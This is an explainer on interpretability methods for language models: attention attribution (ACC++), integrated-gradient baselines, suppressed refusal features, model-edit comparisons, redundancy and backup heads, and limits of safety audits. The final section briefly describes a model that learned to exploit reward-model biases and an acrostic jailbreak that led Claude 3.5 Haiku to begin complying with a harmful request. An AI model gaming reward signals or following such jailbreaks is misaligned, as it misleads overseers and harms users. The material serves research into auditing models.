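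Each signal adds a positive or negative amount to the score of every token the head can attend to. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by how much they contribute to the weight of the chosen token. It then removes the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recalculating the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the explanation. The method repeats this for the earlier attention heads that produced those signals to build a circuit for the prompt.

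The baseline appears in an appendix. The path for integrated gradients is z(t) = t × S, where S is the list of actual scores and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 every score is zero, so softmax gives every token the same weight. The hidden baseline is therefore a head that spreads its attention evenly, and by completeness the attributions for token s add up to

Aₛ − 1/d

where Aₛ is its actual weight. In the two-token example, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the query feature is the only source of the difference in scores, it gets the full 0.4 that the frozen graph left out.

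All-zero scores are a better baseline here than in UnpackLM. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights anywhere along the path, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point.

A made-up example with three tokens shows how the choice of comparison affects the ranking. The scores are 4, 2 and −10, and the first token has a weight of 0.88. Each component affects the score of just one token:

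| Component | Added to the scores | Share under ACC | Share under ACC++ | Change in weight if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 for token 1 | 4 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| B | +2 for token 2 | −1 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| C | −10 for token 3 | 5 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Total | | 8 | 0.55 | |

ACC ranks C highest because C greatly lowers the average score of the other tokens. But removing C has little effect, since token 3 would get little attention even with a score of zero. ACC++ ranks A highest, which matches the effect of removing it.

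ACC++ still gives C a credit of 0.139, about ten times the effect of removing it (0.014). This is because the path starts from a baseline that puts a third of the attention on token 3, so C gets credit for moving attention away from token 3, which would have received less than 2% of the attention even without C.

Uniform attention can also be an unusual state for a head. Some heads by default place most of their attention on one token, called an *attention sink*, which is often the first in the text. If a head that can attend to ten tokens always gives 0.8 of its attention to the first, ACC++ has to explain a difference of 0.7 from the uniform value of 0.1, even though the head is attending as it usually does.

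### A counterfactual without a second prompt

Franco and Crovella define the goal of ACC as finding components such that the attention would not have occurred if those components had not written to certain directions. This goal is counterfactual, even though ACC estimates it from a single run and they advertise the method with the words "No counterfactuals, no patching, no SAEs" (sparse autoencoders).

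Franco and colleagues say, more precisely, that ACC++ needs no counterfactual *inputs*, and they openly describe the removal of signals as a counterfactual search. The method doesn't require a second prompt or another run of the model, because it can subtract a signal's contribution from the stored scores and apply softmax to the result. Under Mueller's broader use of the word, each removal is a counterfactual because it replaces a signal with zero.

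The threshold adds another comparison. Franco and colleagues set it at k/d, which is k times the weight each of the d tokens would get under uniform attention. They chose k from the distribution of attention weights in their data, where values between 1.5 and 2.5 separated ordinary weights from unusually large ones. With k = 2.5 and ten tokens, the threshold is 0.25. If a token has a weight of 0.6, the selected signals explain why it is above 0.25, while the attributions used to rank them explain why it is 0.6 rather than the uniform 0.1. Lower values of k give larger circuits. Franco and colleagues leave a more principled rule for choosing k to future work.

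In the three-token example, k = 1.5 gives a threshold of 0.5. Removing A reduces the weight to 0.12, so ACC++ stops with A alone. ACC needs both C and A to account for its total of 8. The same difference appears in the circuits that Franco and colleagues traced in real models (the numbers are averages over prompts):

| Task and model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
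|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gendered pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Gendered pronouns, GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Gendered pronouns, Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
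| Greater-than, Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

Only part of the reduction comes from the new comparison. ACC++ also considers each combination of component and direction, whereas ACC selects them separately, and this makes ACC++'s selections more precise. The table doesn't show how much each change contributes.

A smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate. The search continues until the attention weight falls below the threshold, so meeting that criterion isn't independent evidence of accuracy. Franco and colleagues provide better evidence by removing selected signals from the running model. These removals barely changed the residual stream, but they affected the model's performance on indirect objects much more than removing random signals did.

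They also found that GPT-2 Small uses different signals for indirect objects depending on the order of the names, which a common contrast would have missed. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated description labels "second item in a parallel pair". A later head uses this signal to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, that later head relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

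Nanda's pair of prompts about John and Mary can't reveal this mark, because they share the same first clause. ACC++ can find it because it compares the signal with zero instead of with its value on the other prompt. But Franco and colleagues had to compare circuits from many prompts to learn that the mechanism depends on the order of the names.

The circuits leave out some information that attribution graphs provide. ACC++ can identify a feed-forward layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the layer to produce it. If the layer combined "Texas" and "capital" into a signal for "Austin", the circuit would show only that the signal came from that layer.

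## Suppressed features and redundant causes

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, it replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Ameisen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a group of "can't answer" features. These features promote the apology, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model names Jordan's sport partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. An attribution graph omits this cause because, by default, it shows only active features.

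### Declining by default

In a companion study, the Anthropic team traced the mechanism with a graph for the Batkin prompt. Features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation feed directly into the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, and they also seem to switch on by default whenever a name appears. Other features push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

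On the Jordan prompt, features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The latter are then either inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. The researchers tested this account by changing the features, and also tried questions that ask for a paper by a named researcher:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
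| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | The model sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | The model doesn't decline |
| A paper by a lesser-known researcher | Activate "known answer" | The model invents an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | The model eventually declines instead of naming a paper he didn't write |

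All the results except the third support the account. As in other case studies, however, the researchers had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activations.

The last row shows why inactive features matter. Without intervention, the model credits Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. The "known answer" features are weakly active, apparently because his name is familiar, and they suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model doesn't have the answer. To explain this mistake, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are not more active.

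### How strong suppression disappears

Let k be the activation of a "known answer" feature, g the activation of a "can't answer" feature, and the answer's score

g = ReLU(1 − 2k)

answer = 2 − 3g

The 1 inside the ReLU represents the default to decline. With an unknown name, k = 0, so g = 1 and the score is −1. With a known name, k = 1, so g = 0 and the score is 2. Removing k on the known-name prompt therefore lowers the score by 3.

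The graph for the second prompt has no node for g, which is the only route from k to the answer. It gives k no credit. With a name that the model recognises only faintly, the result is different:

| k | g | Score | Credit to k in the graph | Drop in score if k is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

At k = 0.4, g is still slightly active, so the graph includes it. The edge from k to g is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, and the edge from g to the answer has a weight of −3, so k gets a credit of 2.4 along this path. If k suppressed g completely, the graph would omit g and the path through it.

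Integrated gradients recover the missing credit. As k rises from 0 to 0.5, the score rises by 6 per unit of k, because each unit of k removes 2 units of g and each unit of g lowers the score by 3. Above 0.5, g is off and the slope is zero. The average slope from k = 0 to k = 1 is 3, and k changes by 1, so k's attribution is 3.

The linearization hides the effect, because the graph uses the slope at k = 1, which is zero, for the whole range from k = 0 to k = 1. The zero baseline isn't the cause, since IG also compares k with zero.

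A researcher who suspects that g matters could add it to the graph by hand. The edge from k to g would be −2, which shows the suppression. But the edge from g to the answer would be 0 × (−3) = 0, because g has the same value as its baseline. If we instead use a baseline of 1, which is g's value in the second prompt, where the name is unknown, and the value it would have had without the suppression, the edge becomes (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3.

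### Searching for inactive features

Adding features by hand requires a hypothesis about which to add. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this loses some of the benefit of their method, which is meant for exploring a model without hypotheses. A prompt leaves tens of millions of features inactive, and the researchers want to find those that could easily have been active.

To study known and unknown names, the researchers compared pairs of prompts and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They expect such pairs to be key to many future analyses. This is a significant concession, because their method can build a graph from a single prompt.

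They also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. The search would remove each active feature in turn and record which inactive ones switch on. In the example above, removing k would reveal g.

However, this search can miss a feature with two suppressors. Suppose g = ReLU(1 − 2k − 2m), with k = m = 1. Removing either suppressor alone leaves a sum of −1 inside the ReLU, so g stays off until both are removed. With 1,000 active features, there are 1,000 single removals to test but 499,500 pairs.

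Researchers could also study the transcoder's weights directly, since they are the same for every prompt and include the weight of −2 from k to g. Many of these weights, though, are *interference*, side effects of representing a huge number of features in a limited space. Researchers could filter these out by keeping only weights between features that are often active together. But k switches g off, so the two are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such a filter would miss important inhibitory weights. It is more likely to remove a connection when one feature reliably suppresses the other.

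### Editing the model instead of the prompt

*Circuit-Diff* finds inactive features by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model. It starts with a fact that Gemma-2 2B recalls correctly, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It then uses MEMIT, an editing method, to adjust the weights of several layers so that the model outputs "Rome" instead. It builds an attribution graph for each version of the model, using the same prompt and transcoder, and compares the two graphs.

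Each feature's score is the change in its activation divided by the larger of its activations before and after the edit. A fall from 4 to 3 gives −0.25. A feature that the edit switches on gets +1 and counts as having appeared, and one that it switches off gets −1 and counts as having disappeared.

The features that appear are missing from the original graph. In the Eiffel Tower example, the highest-ranked one responds to phrases such as "in Rome, Italy", and others respond to Roman mythology and the papacy. The highest-ranked feature that disappears responds to text about Paris landmarks.

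Most of the changes have little to do with the edited fact. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graph had appeared after the edit, and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. The researchers therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, whose answers the edit should not affect. When they kept only features whose activation changes were larger than 99% of the changes on those prompts, the shares fell to 14.0% and 3.2%.

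To test whether the selected features mattered, they changed whole groups of them in the unedited model, for 24 different edits. They compared each group with an equally large one chosen by ordinary influence on the answer. The table shows the effect of the top 5% on the answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit:

| Test | Noise filter | Features chosen by comparing graphs | Features chosen by influence alone |
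|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | No | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer | Yes | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | No | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | Yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The comparison helped find features that support the new answer. For finding features that support the old answer, influence in the original graph worked about as well or better. The researchers tried several strengths for each change, up to eight times the feature's activation, and reported the most effective one, so these numbers don't measure how much the features contribute at their normal activations.

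The method also depends on a transcoder trained on the original model. The replacement score, which measures how much influence can be traced back to the prompt, typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about other subjects. The transcoder's errors therefore obscure the edited model's graph most on the prompts that matter most for the comparison. One feature that appeared in the Eiffel Tower example was also among the top features for 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated, which suggests that it reflects the editing procedure rather than the fact.

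Editing the model requires no second prompt, but it still requires a contrast. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" reveals features for Rome, while changing it to "Cairo" would reveal others. Features that matter equally for the original and replacement cities have the same activation in both graphs, so comparing the graphs doesn't reveal them. An edit that made the model forget Michael Jordan might reveal the "can't answer" features, but these experiments only replaced one answer with another.

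### Production and dependence

The missing credit for k is an error only if the graph is supposed to show everything the answer depends on. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations. An event e *depends* on c if e would not have happened without c, and c *produces* e if c helps bring e about.

Hall discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which heavy rain in April prevents a forest from burning down in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain, there would have been no forest left to burn, so the June fire depends on the rain. But the rain did not produce the fire, which came from the lightning and the dry wood.

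The rain prevented a May fire that would have prevented the June one. Philosophers call this *double prevention*. A "known answer" feature, k, has the same role when it stops the "can't answer" feature, g, from lowering the score. The answer depends on k, but k doesn't produce it, because g passes nothing on to the answer.

According to Hall, three principles hold for production:

- **Transitivity:** if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e.
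- **Locality:** an unbroken chain of intermediate events connects a cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness:** whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature.

Two other principles hold for dependence. Counterfactual dependence between separate events is enough for causation, and *omissions*, events that fail to happen, can be both causes and effects. Hall argues that all five principles are true, but that no single relation can satisfy them all.

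The production view of causation offers the best defence of tracing without contrasts. An attribution graph describes the signals that components sent on this run, and it connects the prompt to the output through unbroken paths that we can follow edge by edge. For "Basketball", it shows how features for Jordan and for naming a sport combine to produce the answer. On this view, omissions can't produce anything, so the graph is right to leave out a "can't answer" feature that was off. The developers also don't need to specify what would have happened otherwise, because the graph only records what happened.

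The defence works better for the list of steps than for the numbers on the edges. As in the constant-shift test, adding 1 to a feature's activation on every prompt and adjusting later biases to compensate would change the feature's edges but not the model's outputs. We therefore can't read an edge's size as the amount the feature contributed unless an activation of zero means the feature is absent.

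Mueller considers a similar theory, in which causes transfer a conserved quantity to their effects, as one billiard ball transfers momentum to another. He asks what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer. He notes a resemblance to information flow routes, but these measure how similar vectors are, so they may not identify the causes. Relevance propagation keeps a total constant from layer to layer, but the researcher calculates that total backwards after the run, so it isn't a quantity that the network passes forwards.

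Skow (2023) argues in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* that double prevention falls short of causation only in cases of "blocking", where the preventer is stopped before it has begun to prevent anything. In the toy model, k blocks g by keeping it from ever switching on, so Skow's view would also support leaving k out of a graph of causes.

Even so, many users of these graphs want to know what the model's output depends on. Anyone trying to predict when the model will invent an answer needs to know that the "known answer" features suppress its refusal, whether or not this counts as causation in the strict sense.

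### Two causes where one would do

Redundancy hides causes from ablation, just as suppression hides them from attribution graphs. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if we remove just one throw, so testing one throw at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

The function min(1, a + b) behaves in the same way. At a = b = 1, it outputs 1, and either input would be enough. Removing both would reduce the output to 0, but the methods divide the credit differently:

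| Method | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG, baseline (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The slopes at (1, 1) are zero because the output has already reached its limit. IG from (0, 0) includes the first half of the path, where both slopes are 1. With the baseline (0, 1), the output is already 1 at the start, so there is no change in output to divide between the inputs. The same thing happens when a researcher writes a second prompt that removes one cause but leaves the other.

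An attribution graph can do better than gradient times input here. A network could compute the function as a + b − h, where h = ReLU(a + b − 1). At (1, 1), h equals 1. The graph would show a direct contribution of 1 from a to the output, and another path on which a activates h and h subtracts 1. These cancel when added, but the graph keeps them separate, and the pruning method from the section on attribution graphs uses absolute values, so both inputs would remain visible.

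Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, since people can often remove many weights without much loss of performance. For example, one neuron might detect geographical terms and another political terms, and either could be enough to predict the name of a country on some prompts. An experiment that ablates one neuron at a time could miss both. He also argues that missing even a few causes is a problem, because if models represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will systematically overlook those kinds.

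But he acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this kind of exact, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Several components usually contribute to an effect, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. The min(1, a + b) example shows that a failure is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

His main recommendation is to activate components that are off as well as ablating those that are on. At (0, 0), switching on either a or b raises the output from 0 to 1, which reveals its effect. At (1, 1), increasing either one doesn't change the output. The test therefore needs an input on which neither cause is active, which usually means a second prompt. Alternatively, researchers can ablate groups of components, but there are too many groups to test them all.

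Ablation can also miss causes that work mainly through other features. An earlier study of Pythia 70M found a feature for continuing sequences, but the study's circuit didn't show how the model computed that feature. The study had selected components by their effect on the final output. When Mueller measured effects on the sequence feature instead, he found that the number and list features described in the first section feed into it. An attribution graph traces inputs to intermediate features by default.

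Solving redundancy may not solve suppression. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual theories of causation handle redundant causes with a strategy that gives the wrong answer in one double-prevention scenario. They propose a different theory that they say handles both.

### Backups that switch on

Some components become active only when another stops working. Suppose an attention head contributes a = 1 to the output, and a later head contributes b = ReLU(0.8 − a). Normally b is 0, so the output, a + b, is 1.

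| Test | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove a and let b respond | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Remove a and hold b at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing *a* lowers the output by only 0.2 because *b* compensates. If we hold *b* fixed, removing *a* lowers the output by 1, which is also the credit an attribution graph would give *a*. The value of 1 is how much *a* contributed when the model produced this output, while 0.2 is how much the output would fall without *a*.

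Mueller writes that in such cases ablation finds the active component but not its backup, unless researchers ablate the active one first. This claim assumes that the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If b were ReLU(1 − a), removing a would leave the output at 1, and researchers would miss both.

Large models seem to have backups. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the compensation in their "Aunt Sally" experiment comes from a "hydra head" effect, in which a later head starts attending to a token when an earlier head stops. They leave a detailed study to future work.

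This matters when trying to disable a behaviour, because a graph may correctly identify the head responsible for a harmful answer on one prompt but can't show a backup that was inactive. Removing the head might then make little difference, as in the second row of the table. Finding out requires removing the head and letting the model's other activations change in response.

### Dormant mechanisms and model audits

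A mechanism can also be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer is 2 + 5t, where t is 1 if the prompt contains a particular phrase and 0 otherwise. On a prompt without the phrase, t is 0, so it has no node in the graph. Ablating t changes nothing, and IG with a baseline of zero assigns it an attribution of zero.

IG could recover the suppressor k because k was active on the prompt. Here the cause, t, is inactive, so all three methods correctly assign it zero attribution. Comparing the model with an earlier version on the same prompt wouldn't help, since t would be 0 in both graphs. To see t's effect, researchers need to use a prompt that contains the phrase or activate t themselves.

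Tracing more prompts helps only if one of them activates the mechanism. If the phrase occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Activating features artificially could reveal the mechanism without the phrase, but there are tens of millions of features to try. Even a large effect would show only what the feature can do, not whether any realistic prompt would activate it.

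No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often single-prompt graphs miss a mechanism that is inactive on the traced prompts. The closest example is another case study by the Anthropic team, who examined a model that had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even when it didn't belong.

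The researchers found a feature that represented these biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as conversations with the assistant, whatever the topic, but on only one of the 100 when the same text appeared without that formatting. Suppressing features related to the biases reduced the behaviour. In one example, the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about the task after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

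This is encouraging for audits of mechanisms that are almost always on, since any of the 100 conversations could have revealed the feature. But an audit that used only plain text would probably have missed it, and a mechanism that requires a rare phrase would be even harder to find.

A similar problem arose when the same team studied a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out a dangerous word from the initials of other words and beginning to comply with a harmful request. The graphs showed what led to each part of the response but not why the refusal features had stayed inactive. The researchers compared the prompt with a direct version of the request, which the model refused. They concluded that the tricked model had not connected the dangerous word with the request for instructions until it restated the request in its reply. When they activated a feature for that connection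 earlier, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse immediately.

The team warns that its methods are very likely to miss important safety-relevant computations, so an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. For example, suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and our audit would detect it 20% of the time, with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 8%. If the mechanism would be dormant on every prompt we trace, the audit could not detect it, and the probability stays at 10%.
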